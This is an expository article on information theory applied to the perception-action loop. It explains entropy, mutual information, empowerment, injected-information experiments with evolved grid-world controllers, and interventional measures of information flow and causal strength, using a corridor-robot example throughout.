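# Empowerment and Information Flow in the Sensorimotor Loop

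## The loop between an agent and its surroundings

The sensorimotor loop, also called the perception-action loop, is the cycle in which an agent's sensing shapes its actions, and its actions shape what it senses later by changing the world or the agent's place in it. The agent may be a bacterium, a person or a robot. From about 2000, researchers in artificial life and robotics began to measure this loop with information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. They ask how many bits pass around the loop, which parts of it causally affect which others, and how much an agent could influence what it will sense. Two of their measures are information flow, which measures the size of a causal effect in bits, and empowerment, which is the most information an agent could send from its actions to its own later sensor readings. Both use the same small model of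 the loop and a few formulas.

A two-wheeled robot drives down a corridor with one sensor, which measures the distance to whatever is in front of it. As the robot approaches a wall, the reading drops. At some threshold the controller, a short program, reverses the wheels, and the reading rises again. The sensor reading therefore affects how the robot moves, which in turn affects the next reading. Experiments with real robots in this research can be just as simple. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) laid a Sony AIBO robot dog on a desk and let it only tilt its head, while an infrared sensor in the head measured distances of up to about a metre.

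In *Organization of the Information Flow in the Perception-Action Loop of Evolved Agents* (2004), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, then at the University of Hertfordshire, started from an interest in how sensors evolve and found that they often could not separate a sensor from what the agent has to do. They took an example from the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio. Skilled Tetris players rotate a falling block while part of it is still off the screen, so that they can see its shape sooner.

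### Four variables, unrolled in time

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Tracking Information Flow through the Environment* (2004) divides the whole system into four parts. Each part is a random variable, a quantity that takes one of several values with definite probabilities. The subscript t counts time steps.

| Variable | In the corridor robot | Depends directly on |
|---|---|---|
| Rₜ, the rest of the system | the robot's position and wheels, the walls, doors, passers-by | Rₜ₋₁ and Aₜ₋₁ |
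| Sₜ, the sensor state | the distance reading | Rₜ |
| Mₜ, the memory | whatever the controller has stored | Sₜ₋₁ and Mₜ₋₁ |
| Aₜ, the action | the command to the wheels or the lamp | Sₜ and Mₜ |

The robot's body belongs to the environment, R. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) explains that this is because the action is only the signal sent to the motors. If a wheel slips, the slip is part of the environment's response to that signal. Sensor noise also counts as part of the environment.

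Drawn as a circle, the loop is awkward to analyse, since everything in it influences everything else. Unrolling it in time removes the circle. The sensor state at step t influences the action at step t, the action influences the rest of the system at step t+1, and that determines the next sensor state. No arrow ever points backwards. The result is a Bayesian network: a diagram of arrows without cycles, plus a rule for each variable that gives its probabilities once the values of its parents (the variables with arrows into it) are known. Given its parents, a variable is independent of everything that does not lie downstream of it. The probability of an entire history is therefore a product of small factors:

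p(history) = p(r₀) p(m₀) × the product over all t of p(sₜ|rₜ) p(aₜ|sₜ,mₜ) p(mₜ₊₁|sₜ,mₜ) p(rₜ₊₁|rₜ,aₜ)

Calling the network *causal* adds the claim that each arrow stands for an actual mechanism. *Higher coordination with less control* (Zahedi, Ay and Der, 2010) gives an example of a dependence that doesn't meet this condition. Anyone with enough data can compute the probability of the present sensor state given the previous memory state, but no mechanism joins the two directly. In the corridor, the stored plan predicts the next reading only because the plan controls the wheels, which move the robot.

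Researchers draw the arrows differently. In Zahedi and colleagues' model, the sensor state feeds into memory, and the action depends on memory alone. They leave out an arrow from action to memory, arguing that a robot learns what it did only through its sensors. Biehl and colleagues include that arrow but note that it matters only when the action is chosen partly at random, because otherwise the memory state already determines the action. Many treatments, including *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* (2025), drop M and consider an agent with no memory.

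### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks at it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If the corridor robot reads "near" or "far" with equal probability, the reading's entropy is 1 bit. If it reads "near" three times out of four, the entropy falls to 0.81 bits, because a guess of "near" is now usually right.

The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Mutual information is the difference that knowing Y makes:

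I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose a wall is equally likely to be near or far, and the sensor is correct nine times out of ten. Then 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after a reading, so the reading carries 0.53 bits of information about the wall's distance.

Conditional mutual information is the same difference for someone who already knows a third variable:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Knowing Z can lower the mutual information between two variables. Two perfect sensors aimed at the same door, which is open or shut with equal probability, share 1 bit, but 0 bits given the state of the door. Knowing Z can also raise the mutual information. If a button toggles a lamp, and the lamp's earlier state and the decision to press are independent fair coin flips, then the decision and the lamp's final state share 0 bits, but 1 bit given the earlier state.

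These quantities depend only on probabilities. Klyubin and colleagues count this as a strength, since relabelling the readings or swapping wheels for legs leaves the method unchanged. It is also a limitation, because one bit about an approaching truck counts as much as one bit about the colour of the wallpaper.

### Ashby and Gibson

The idea that control requires information is older than this research. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, stated it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as the law of requisite variety. A regulator tries to keep some outcome steady despite disturbances. Assume that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then with eight possible disturbances and two possible responses, the regulator cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below four. To hold the outcome constant, it needs eight responses.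 If all the cases are equally likely, the disturbances have 3 bits of variety and the responses have 1, which leaves at least 2 bits in the outcomes. Each bit of variety in the responses can cancel at most one bit of disturbance.

In 2000, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd used Shannon's information theory to describe control as information passing from the controlled system to the controller and back. They modelled a single time step. The Hertfordshire model extends this to any number of steps, and with more than one step, an agent's action can affect what it senses later.

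James J. Gibson, an American psychologist of vision, held that animals perceive their surroundings in terms of what they can do there, and he named these possibilities affordances. A surface that is nearly level, nearly flat, large enough and rigid affords standing to a human being, an example that *The Human Visual System Can Inspire New Interaction Paradigms for LLMs* (2025) repeats from Gibson's 1979 book, *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) traces the loop itself further back, to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who in 1909 wrote of an animal's *Umwelt*, its surroundings as they exist for that animal. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv also take the agent's point of view in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), where they judge actions purely by what the agent perceives of their results. On their account, an agent with a hundred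 different actions has no control over the world if the result always looks the same to it.

Gibson himself rejected measuring this information in bits. His unpublished note *“Information” in Visual Theory* (1969) distinguished the impulses in the optic nerve from the information in the light that reaches a point of observation. The information in the light lies outside the observer, who only has to attend to it. Nobody sends it, and it doesn't need decoding. He kept this view in his 1979 book, writing that "the world does not speak to the observer" and that the information for perception "cannot be defined and measured as Claude Shannon's information can be."

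In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv quote this passage and take Gibson's main argument to be that a theory of communication does not apply because the environment does not intend to tell anyone anything. They reply that Ashby, and later Touchette and Lloyd, had already applied information theory to perception and action without assuming any intention.

The reply seems plainly right that information does not require intention. Mutual information depends only on probabilities, and the width of a tree ring carries information about rainfall in a past year, though no one sent it. But the reply does not address the rest of Gibson's view. He cared about how structure in the light specifies particular things, such as a ledge that will bear one's weight, while a measurement of 0.53 bits is the same whether it concerns a ledge or a lamp. That loss is tolerable when measuring how strongly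 an agent can affect its own sensors, but it is a more serious problem for a theory of seeing.

### Watching an action and setting it

Mutual information is also symmetric, meaning I(X;Y) equals I(Y;X), and this limitation causes more trouble in practice. Klyubin and colleagues point out that the symmetry makes it acausal. A high value between a robot's actions and its later readings does not establish that the actions affected those readings.

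The corridor robot parked in front of a sliding door shows how badly this can fail. The sensor reads "near" when the door is shut and "far" when it is open. The door is shut half the time, and it stays as it was from one step to the next with probability 0.9. The controller turns the lamp on when the reading is "near" and off when it is "far". Nothing in the corridor responds to the lamp.

Someone who logs the lamp and the next sensor reading will find "near" after 90 per cent of the lit steps and 10 per cent of the dark ones. The action and the later reading therefore share 0.53 bits of information, even though the lamp has no effect on the reading. The door's earlier state is a common cause of both. It lit the lamp through the sensor and, because doors tend to stay put, also largely determined the next reading.

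An intervention removes the confusion. The experimenter takes over the switch and lights the lamp regardless of the reading, which cuts the lamp off from its usual cause. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose theory of causal networks this research uses, writes the resulting probability as p(y|do(x)), to keep it apart from the ordinary conditional probability p(y|x). Here p(near next|lamp on) is 0.9, while p(near next|do(lamp on)) is 0.5, the same as for do(lamp off). If z stands for the common cause, and there are no others, the two probabilities come apart in a single factor:

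p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

p(y|do(x)) = Σ p(z) p(y|x,z)

An observer who sees the lamp lit has evidence that the door is shut, so they weight the door's states by p(z|x). If they light the lamp themselves, they learn nothing about the door, so the weights stay at p(z).

Suppose a door with a light detector replaces the ordinary one. Its next state depends only on the light, not on its own past. It shuts with probability 0.9 after a lit step and opens with probability 0.9 after a dark one. With the same controller, a "near" reading still lights the lamp and another "near" still follows nine times out of ten, so the log has exactly the same statistics as before. But p(near next|do(lamp on)) is now 0.9. The robot has a good deal of control over what it will sense, whereas it had none with the ordinary door, yet an observer could not tell from the log, however long, which door is in the corridor.

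Conditioning on the earlier reading does not solve the problem. I(Aₜ;Sₜ₊₁|Sₜ) is exactly 0 with both doors, because the earlier reading determines the action, so the action adds no information about the next reading. Zero is correct for the ordinary door but wrong for the light-sensitive one.

An agent acts on what it senses, and what it senses depends on the world, which has regularities of its own that also affect the next reading. A correlation between an action and later sensing may therefore come from the action, from those regularities, or from both. These sources are hardest to separate when the controller always takes the same action in the same situation, because an observer never sees what would follow a different action.

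Klyubin and colleagues note that Pearl's calculus can recover causal effects from recorded data alone under certain conditions, for instance in simulations where the whole state of the system is visible at successive steps. Even then, the formula for p(y|do(x)) requires a value of p(y|x,z) for each combination of action and state. The parked robot never lights its lamp in front of an open door, so its recorded data can't supply the value for that combination. With the AIBO, they used random actions instead. The robot set its head to a random tilt every two seconds, which was long enough for the effect of one tilt to end before the next began. Because the tilt was chosen independently of the sensor, any dependence of the next reading on the tilt had to be caused by the tilt. Random tilts show what the body and the desk make possible, but not how a controller would normally use it.

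## Tracing injected information through the loop

A robot that tilts its head at random, as the AIBO did, doesn't use what it senses. A controller that responds to its sensor can usually do better, and Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), derived a limit on how much sensing can help. They treat control as the removal of uncertainty. A system starts in an unknown state X, the controller's state C selects an action, and the system ends in state X′. Bringing the system to a target and holding it there requires the final entropy H(X′) to be small, however large the initial entropy H(X) was.

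An open-loop controller picks its action without looking at the system, so I(X;C) = 0. A closed-loop controller has a sensor that makes C depend on X, and I(X;C) is then the number of bits it has gathered. The bound is

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

where ΔH_open is the largest reduction in entropy that any action can produce without sensing. Each bit gathered therefore buys at most one bit of extra reduction.

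Touchette and Lloyd give a short proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). Once the controller has its reading, it applies one action to a system about which H(X|C) bits of uncertainty remain on average. It is now in the same position as an open-loop controller, so it can remove at most ΔH_open of those bits. Anyone who doesn't know the reading is at least as uncertain about the outcome as the controller is. H(X′) is therefore at least H(X|C) − ΔH_open, and subtracting this from H(X) gives the bound. ΔH_open has to be a maximum over all possible distributions of the starting state because a reading changes the distribution that the action works on, and an action that is useless on the original distribution may be effective on the new one.

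Suppose the system is a single binary digit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. The target is 0. Without a sensor, neither action helps, because flipping a random digit gives another random digit, so ΔH_open is 0. A controller that reads the digit and flips it only when it is 1 always leaves it at 0, so it gathers one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the reading carries 0.53 bits, the final digit is wrong one time in ten, and the entropy falls by the same 0.53 bits.

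The controller does not always remove as many bits of uncertainty as the sensor supplies. If the digit is 1 only a quarter of the time, the same sensor supplies 0.41 bits, but the same rule removes only 0.34. The other 0.07 bits remain in the controller as information about the final digit that it has not used for control. The final digit is wrong a quarter of the time after a reading of 1, but less than 4 per cent of the time after a reading of 0, so the reading still helps predict the outcome.

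How much sensing matters depends on the available actions. If the controller has a third action, "set to 0", it needs no sensor. In a chaotic system, by contrast, if every action stretches the range of possible states by a factor of 2^λ, the controller must gather at least λ bits per step just to stop the range from growing.

### Adding a marker

The bound limits what a reading can achieve in one step, but it does not show where the information goes afterwards. In a loop that runs for many steps, the information can pass into memory, out again as a movement, into the agent's position, and back through the sensor.

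To trace information through the loop, Klyubin and colleagues (2004) inject it by setting a variable X at random, independently of the system's past and present state. They then let the system run and compute the mutual information I(X;Y) between the injected value and any later variable Y. As with the AIBO's random tilts, any dependence of Y on X must then be an effect of X. For the corridor robot, this would mean flipping a coin to decide whether to light the lamp. The lamp and the next reading would then share 0 bits in front of the ordinary door and 0.53 bits in front of the light-sensitive one. The robot's log was not enough to distinguish these two cases.

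### What evolved controllers remember

Klyubin and colleagues first used the method on an agent that has to remember where it started. The agent moves on an infinite grid with a source at the centre, whose signal weakens with the square of the distance. Its sensor indicates which of the four adjacent cells has the strongest signal, with ties broken at random, and at every step the agent moves one cell north, east, south or west. The injected information is the starting position R₀, which is equally likely to be any cell of a square around the source. The score is I(R₀;Mₜ′), the number of bits the controller's memory holds about that position at the final step t′.

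A single reading has four possible values, so it carries at most 2 bits, but identifying a cell in a 5 by 5 square takes 4.64 bits. The rest has to come from later readings. An agent two cells east of the source reads "west", and so does an agent that starts one cell further north. If both move west, the first reads "west" again. The second is now on a diagonal, where west and south are equally good, so it reads "south" half the time. That reading rules out the first starting cell, but only a controller that has kept track of the earlier reading can use it.

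Each controller is a finite-state automaton, written as a table that lists a move and a next memory state for every combination of reading and current memory state. Even with two memory states, there are almost 17 million such tables. Klyubin and colleagues searched them by artificial evolution. They began with five random controllers, kept the best five in each generation, and made five mutated copies of each. The main experiment ran for 1,000 generations, with five steps per run, starting squares of 5 by 5 cells, and memories of 1 to about 6 bits.

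Two populations of controllers evolved under different constraints. One had to move wherever the sensor pointed and could use memory only to keep a record. The other could move freely and ended up with clearly more information about the starting position, probably because a move also determines what the agent senses next. An agent that can leave the gradient can go where its next reading will distinguish between starting cells it has not yet told apart.

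As a benchmark, Klyubin and colleagues applied the Information Bottleneck to the complete sequence of readings. This method compresses one variable into a limited number of states while keeping as much information as possible about another. Gradient-followers all move by the same rule, so their memory doesn't affect the readings they receive, and one calculation gives an upper bound for every such controller with a given memory size. An actual controller's task is harder because it must update its memory with each reading as it arrives and can't go back to earlier ones.

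Klyubin and colleagues took the results to suggest that the same bound may apply to the unconstrained controllers. The derivation gives no reason to expect this. A controller that moves differently receives different readings, which might contain more information about the starting position than any gradient-follower's readings do. An evolutionary search did not find such a controller in 1,000 generations, but this is weak evidence that none exists.

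To see what the memories contained, they evolved controllers again with a square of 11 by 11 cells and runs of 15 steps, and mapped the starting cells that led to each final memory state. Specifying a cell in the square takes 6.9 bits, and the largest memory they mapped had eight states, or 3 bits, so it could hold less than half of the information about the starting position. The controllers mostly divided the square into separate regions, one for each state, but some of the codes were more orderly. In a gradient-following controller with eight states, one part of the memory state recorded whether the agent had started in the northern or southern half, and another recorded whether it had started on a black or white cell of a grid coloured like a checkerboard.

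The agent's movement makes the checkerboard pattern easy to detect, though it seems an odd thing to remember. Every move takes the agent to a cell of the other colour. Once a gradient-follower reaches the source, it keeps stepping off and back on, and the colour of its starting cell determines whether it is on the source at odd or even steps. This rhythm appears in its readings. The score did not take into account whether this information would be useful to an animal.

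Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2007) studied such codes at greater length in *Representations of Space and Time in the Maximization of Information Flow*, and included codes for time. Capdepuy (2010) summarises the results in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*. Controllers that were evolved to capture information about time developed a code for it over runs of 15 steps. Klyubin and his colleagues then split the memory into variables that were as independent of each other as possible. For time, one variable distinguished odd steps from even ones, and another showed how near the run was to its beginning or end. For space, one variable separated the upper left of the grid from the lower right, and another separated the upper right from the lower left.

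Together, these two diagonal divisions cut the grid into the same four wedges that a gradient sensor distinguishes. The sensor outputs "south" in the top wedge, "west" in the right-hand one, and so on. The evolved map of space may therefore reflect the sensor as much as the space, so the divisions don't necessarily show that the agents had discovered coordinates.

### Information left in the environment

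An agent can also store information in its environment and retrieve it later. For example, before landing, an airline pilot works out the right flap settings for various speeds and sets markers on the airspeed indicator, so that the crew only have to look at the dial during the landing. In *Tracking Information Flow through the Environment*, Klyubin and colleagues connect this with stigmergy, or indirect communication through the environment, which biologists use to explain how social insects build nests and find food.

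The simplest case uses the same grid world, with one agent that has to send a message to itself. The agent starts at the source with its memory state M₀ chosen at random, which injects log₂|M| bits if the memory has |M| states. After 15 steps the experimenters erase the memory by resetting it to state 1, and after 30 steps they measure I(M₀;M₃₀). Because of the reset, any information about M₀ that the memory holds at step 30 must have passed through the environment at step 15.

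Although the grid never changes, the evolved controllers, which had between 2 and 13 states, stored information in the agent's position and recovered it after the reset. A controller with four states could do this by walking north, east, south or west according to its state. After the reset, the sensor points back towards the source, so a single reading recovers both bits. With more than four states, one reading is not enough, and the agent has to move about to find out where it is. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to going to sleep in a particular room as a reminder of what to do in the morning.

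A second experiment used a sender, a receiver and a box that the sender could push. The box gave off the same kind of signal as the source, altering the gradient around it, but neither agent had a specific sensor for boxes. At step 15 the experimenters removed the sender and placed the receiver at the source with its memory in a fixed state, so only the box's position could carry the message. When the sender started at a random position within an area of 11 by 11 cells, the best pairs of controllers transmitted at most 1 bit. They transmitted more when the sender always started at the source, presumably because the sender no longer had to find the box. In nearly all of the evolved solutions, the sender either left the box in the centre or pushed it in a straight line in one of the four directions.

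The receiver's memory sometimes also contained information about where the sender had started, although the experimenters had not selected for this. The sender's route to the box affected where the box ended up, so the receiver picked up this information along with the message.

### Branches that do not add up

When injected information takes more than one route through the loop, the amounts on each route can't simply be added like the water in two branches of a river. Suppose the self-messaging agent has stored an injected bit in its position and still has it in memory. Memory and position each hold 1 bit about M₀, but the total is still 1 bit because both hold the same one. Klyubin and colleagues therefore measured memory and position together, as I(M₀;Mₜ,Rₜ), as well as each alone.

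The sum can also be too small. Suppose the memory holds a random digit, the key, and the position holds the injected digit if the key is 0 and its opposite if the key is 1. As with the toggled lamp and its earlier state, each branch alone carries 0 bits about the injected digit, but the two together determine it and so carry 1 bit.

This makes a route hard to trace. Someone who checks the variables one at a time will find the injected bit at the start, nothing in the middle, and the whole bit again once the two parts meet. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019) make it a basic requirement that information about a message must not vanish completely from a system and later reappear. They found that simple, intuitive definitions of flow fail this requirement, and they needed a more elaborate one to prove that an unbroken path runs from input to output.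 In *Information and decision-making*, Polani (2020) writes that information is about as important a resource for an organism as energy but, unlike energy, is not additive.

Non-additivity also limits what injection can measure. In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006) compare the method to putting dye in a river. A little dye barely disturbs the water, and because flows of matter add, how the dye divides between the branches shows how the water divides. Injected information has no such fixed relation to the information already present.

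A button that toggles a lamp shows how badly tracing injected information can mislead. Suppose an experimenter presses it at random on one step in a hundred, which injects 0.08 bits. If the lamp was certainly off before, its final state contains all 0.08 bits. If the lamp was equally likely to be on or off, the button works exactly as before, but the final state contains none of the injected information because uncertainty about the initial state hides whether the button was pressed.

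Injecting more information does not solve the problem, because a large injection replaces the normal signal. Suppose the corridor robot lights its lamp on 99 steps out of 100. The lamp's entropy is then 0.08 bits, so it cannot pass more than that to the door. If an experimenter overrides the controller with coin flips while the robot is in front of the light-sensitive door, they will measure 0.53 bits. This correctly measures how the door responds to coin flips, but it greatly overstates how much information the robot normally sends.

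This second difficulty largely doesn't arise with the evolved controllers, because the experimenters injected information at step 0, into a position or a memory that had no earlier causes to override. I(R₀;Mₜ′) is therefore a sound measure of the starting position's total effect on the final memory, although it can't be divided into the bits that passed through the sensor and those that passed through memory. For a loop already in motion, where every variable has causes of its own, Ay and Polani aimed to calculate the flow in the undisturbed system by using Pearl's interventions on a causal model instead of injecting information.

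## Information flow defined by intervention

Ay and Polani, whose 2006 preprint appeared in *Advances in Complex Systems* in 2008, start from a causal model, such as the network for the unrolled loop. Its diagram and probabilities are enough to calculate the result of an intervention without carrying it out. Setting X to a value means deleting X's own factor from the product that gives the probability of a history, substituting the chosen value for X in the other factors, and summing over the variables that don't matter to the question. This works even for values that X never takes by itself, for which an ordinary conditional probability is undefined.

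The flow from X to Y is the mutual information between them when an experimenter sets X, using each value as often as it normally occurs. The corridor robot lights its lamp half the time, so the flow from the lamp to the next reading is 0.53 bits in front of the light-sensitive door and 0 in front of the ordinary one. Setting the lamp by coin flips gave the same two values only because coin flips happen to match the lamp's usual frequencies. For the robot that lights its lamp on 99 steps out of 100, the flow is 0.02 bits, lower than the coin-flip estimate.

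Other quantities are called information flow too. Smirnov derives 11 related measures of causal coupling, including Ay and Polani's flow and the Liang–Kleeman information flow.

### Imposing a third variable

Setting X alone isn't always enough to reveal its effect. The flow from the button to the toggled lamp is 0 if the lamp's initial state is a coin flip, but the button decides the outcome once the experimenter sets the initial state too. Ay and Polani therefore allow for a third variable, or group of variables, Z, which the experimenter imposes, that is, sets by intervention. Y is causally independent of X, imposing Z, if for all values

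p(y|do(x),do(z)) = Σ p(x′|do(z)) p(y|do(x′),do(z))

The right-hand side averages over the values X would take once z is in force. The equation holds only if it makes no difference to Y which value of X the experimenter sets. Information flow measures the departure from it:

I(X→Y|do(Z)) = Σ p(z) p(x|do(z)) p(y|do(x),do(z)) log₂ [p(y|do(x),do(z)) / Σ p(x′|do(z)) p(y|do(x′),do(z))]

where the outer sum runs over x, y and z. In practice, draw z from its usual distribution and impose it. Find the distribution that X has under this intervention, draw x from that, and set X as well. The flow is the mutual information between the x values set in this way and the resulting y, averaged over z. For the toggled lamp, with a fair coin deciding the press and the initial state imposed, it is 1 bit.

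Whether any flow is possible depends only on the diagram. Ay and Polani prove that Y is causally independent of X, imposing Z, in every model with a given diagram if and only if every directed path (one that follows the arrows forwards) from X to Y passes through Z. If every path passes through Z, fixing Z stops any change in X from reaching Y. If some path avoids Z, there is a model with this diagram in which each variable on that path copies the one before it and all other variables are coin flips. Y depends on X in that model, which violates causal independence.

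Verma and Pearl proved a matching theorem for ordinary conditional independence in 1988. Their condition is harder to apply because two variables can also be associated through a common cause, so checking it requires tracing arrows backwards as well as forwards.

A positive flow therefore proves that a directed path avoiding Z exists, but a flow of 0 in a particular model does not rule one out, because effects along two paths can cancel.

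### Three examples

Cancellation is easy to arrange in a diamond-shaped network. Two relays, U and V, each copy the value of a fair coin W. The output T is the exclusive-or (XOR) of U and V, which is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. U and V always agree, so T is always 0. A constant shares no information with any variable, so I(W;T|V) is 0.

If we impose V = 0, the coin stays fair because it lies upstream of V, and U still copies it. T then equals W. If we impose V = 1 instead, T is the opposite of W, which is just as informative, so I(W→T|do(V)) is 1 bit. With nothing imposed, the flow from W to T is 0, because the relays change together. Imposing a variable can thus increase a flow. It can also reduce one. If X has two digits and one of them reaches the output only through V, imposing V removes that digit's contribution. Ay and Polani take the increase as a typical case where information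 does not behave like a flowing material.

The second example keeps the coin and the relays, but T copies U and ignores V. I(U;T|V) is 0 because V already determines U, while the flow I(U→T|do(V)) is 1 bit. If T instead copies U when the relays agree and flips a coin when they disagree, the network behaves exactly as before, because the relays never disagree without intervention. But when V is set to 0, setting U to 0 guarantees that T is 0, while setting U to 1 makes T a coin flip. If U is set to each value equally often, T is 0 three times out of four, which is an entropy of 0.81 bits, and on average 0.5 bits of that remain once U is known. The flow therefore falls from 1 bit to 0.31 bits.

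This result is correct for interventions, because V limits how far U can control T. It is less suited to measuring the flow in an undisturbed system, because it depends on what would happen in states that the system never enters when undisturbed. No recording of the undisturbed system could reveal this.

The third example has two processes, X and Y, that start in opposite states, (0,1) or (1,0) with equal probability. In one version, each process copies the other's state at every step. In the other, each process inverts its own state regardless of the other's. Either way, an observer sees the pair alternate between (0,1) and (1,0). Transfer entropy, which is calculated from observed probabilities, is 0 in both versions.

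Setting X₁ = 0 at the first step does not affect Y₁, which is still 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the processes copy each other, X₂ equals Y₁, and the flow I(Y₁→X₂|do(X₁)) is 1 bit. If each process inverts its own state, X₂ is 1 regardless of Y₁, and the flow is 0.

Ay and Polani give the flow as 1 bit without limiting this to a time step, but their formula, which imposes the whole past of X, gives 1 bit only at the first step. From the second step on, Y's latest state is a copy of an earlier, imposed state of X, so it can't vary and the flow drops to 0. Imposing only X's latest state restores the flow to 1 bit.

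### When the imposed variable fixes the source

The drop comes from the factor p(x|do(z)), which weights the source by its distribution under the intervention. This weighting affects the results more than any other part of the definition. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, point out that the average is then taken over a distribution that may differ from the observed one. That distribution can include combinations that never occur in practice, and it can leave the source with only one possible value.

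The corridor robot has this problem. Imposing the reading "near" in front of the light-sensitive door makes the controller certain to light the lamp. With only one possible action, the action carries no information, so the flow from the lamp to the next reading is 0. Conditional mutual information gave the same wrong answer. The two measures must agree whenever Z causes X, both cause Y, and no other variables are involved, because imposing z then has the same effect on X as observing it. In the diamond, the imposed relay was not a cause of the coin, so the coin could still vary.

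To measure the lamp's effect, it is better not to impose a value on the reading, because setting the lamp already removes the reading's influence on it. The flow calculated this way is 0.53 bits, which is correct.

Because of the weighting, a flow of 0 also does not always imply causal independence. Ay and Polani state that it does as long as every value of Z has positive probability, but the robot is a counterexample. Each reading occurs half the time and the flow with the reading imposed is 0, yet setting the lamp by hand changes the next reading. The implication holds only if every value of X also keeps a positive probability after the experimenter imposes z.

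### Cutting the arrow

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, made this vanishing flow part of a broader criticism. They wanted to measure the strength of a single arrow, or a set of arrows, and proposed five postulates:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the diagram must still fit the data after someone deletes them.
- If X→Y is the whole diagram, its strength is I(X;Y).
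- The strength of X→Y depends only on how Y responds to its parents and on the joint distribution of those parents (locality).
- The strength is at least the conditional mutual information between X and Y, given Y's other parents.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every subset.

Their test case is again an XOR, with Y the XOR of X and Z. X and Z are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and one is an imperfect copy of the other. Setting X alone never changes the probabilities for Y, so the flow with nothing imposed is 0, although the diagram can't explain the data without the arrow from X to Y. With Z imposed, the flow depends on which variable copies which. If X copies Z with an error rate of one in ten, imposing Z leaves X with only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the flow is 0.47 bits. If Z copies X, imposing Z leaves X equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the flow is 1 bit. The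 flow differs even though the joint distribution and the XOR are the same in both cases, which violates locality.

Janzing and colleagues propose to cut the arrow instead. Think of it as a wire from X to Y. Cut the wire, and feed the open end with random values that have X's usual frequencies but no connection to the actual X. The strength is the relative entropy between the original distribution and the one after the cut, a measure in bits of how far apart two distributions are:

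C(X→Y) = Σ p(x,y,z) log₂ [p(y|x,z) / Σ p(x′) p(y|x′,z)]

One of their examples is a vaccine that often fails in the elderly, who are also more eager to get it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of people's age or wishes. The arrow's strength measures how much this would change the pattern of infections.

For the XOR, the wrong digit at the open end turns Y into a coin flip, and the strength is 1 bit at every error rate:

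| Copying errors | Flow, nothing imposed | Flow, Z imposed, X copies Z | Flow, Z imposed, Z copies X | Strength of X→Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Janzing and colleagues also prove that the strength equals I(X;Y|Z) plus a nonnegative term, which accounts for the part of X's influence that conditioning on Z leaves out. With one error in ten, the two terms are 0.47 and 0.53 bits. If X and Z are independent, the second term is 0.

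When strength is measured by cutting arrows, several arrows can each have a strength of 0 but a positive strength together. Suppose an encoder sends one digit down three wires and a decoder takes the majority. Cutting any one wire changes nothing, because the other two outvote it, so each arrow has a strength of 0. All three together have a strength of 1 bit. Someone who removed every wire with a strength of 0 would therefore cut off all communication between the encoder and decoder. Like Ay and Polani's flow, the measure also depends on how Y responds to combinations of X and Z that may never occur.

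Locality seems right for measuring the strength of an arrow, since what happens upstream doesn't change the connection itself. It is less obviously right for measuring the effect of one variable on another under a stated intervention, because that effect should depend on whether the intervention stops the source from varying. Janzing and colleagues don't insist on their postulates for every purpose. They also considered channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any choice of frequencies for X could produce, but preferred to use the actual frequencies because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. Empowerment instead maximises the flow over the frequencies of the agent's actions.

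Ay (2020) later proposed his own repair in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*. Before conditioning on Z, he merges any values of Z that do not affect how Y responds. The light-sensitive door's response does not depend on its earlier state, so "near" and "far" merge into one value, and conditioning on the reading has no effect. The present reading and the lamp together provide 0.53 bits of information about the next reading. The standard chain rule, with the reading taken first, attributes all 0.53 bits to the reading and none to the lamp. Ay's version attributes all of them to the lamp, and the two parts still add up to the total.

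A slight difference between the effects of the two readings undoes this repair, though. If the door shuts after a lit step with probability 0.91 when it was already shut and 0.90 when it was open, the readings no longer merge. The measure becomes conditional mutual information again, and the lamp's share given the reading drops from about 0.53 bits to 0.

### Direct, indirect and intrinsic contributions

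An average over all values of a cause can hide a large effect of one of them. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a lottery. Winning changes a person's spending enormously, but so few people win that the mutual information between winning and spending is close to 0. Schamberg and colleagues therefore measure the effect on Y of each value x of a cause X separately, as the relative entropy between the distribution of Y after do(x) and its distribution when X takes its values at their usual frequencies. They prove that the average of these effects over X equals Ay and Polani's information flow when no other variable is set by intervention.

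Measuring the effect of each action separately gives more detail, as the robot that lights its lamp on 99 steps out of 100 shows. At the light-sensitive door, lighting the lamp has an effect of about 0.0005 bits, because the lamp is usually lit anyway. Leaving it dark has an effect of 2.4 bits. The flow of 0.02 bits is the average of these two effects, weighted by how often the robot takes each action.

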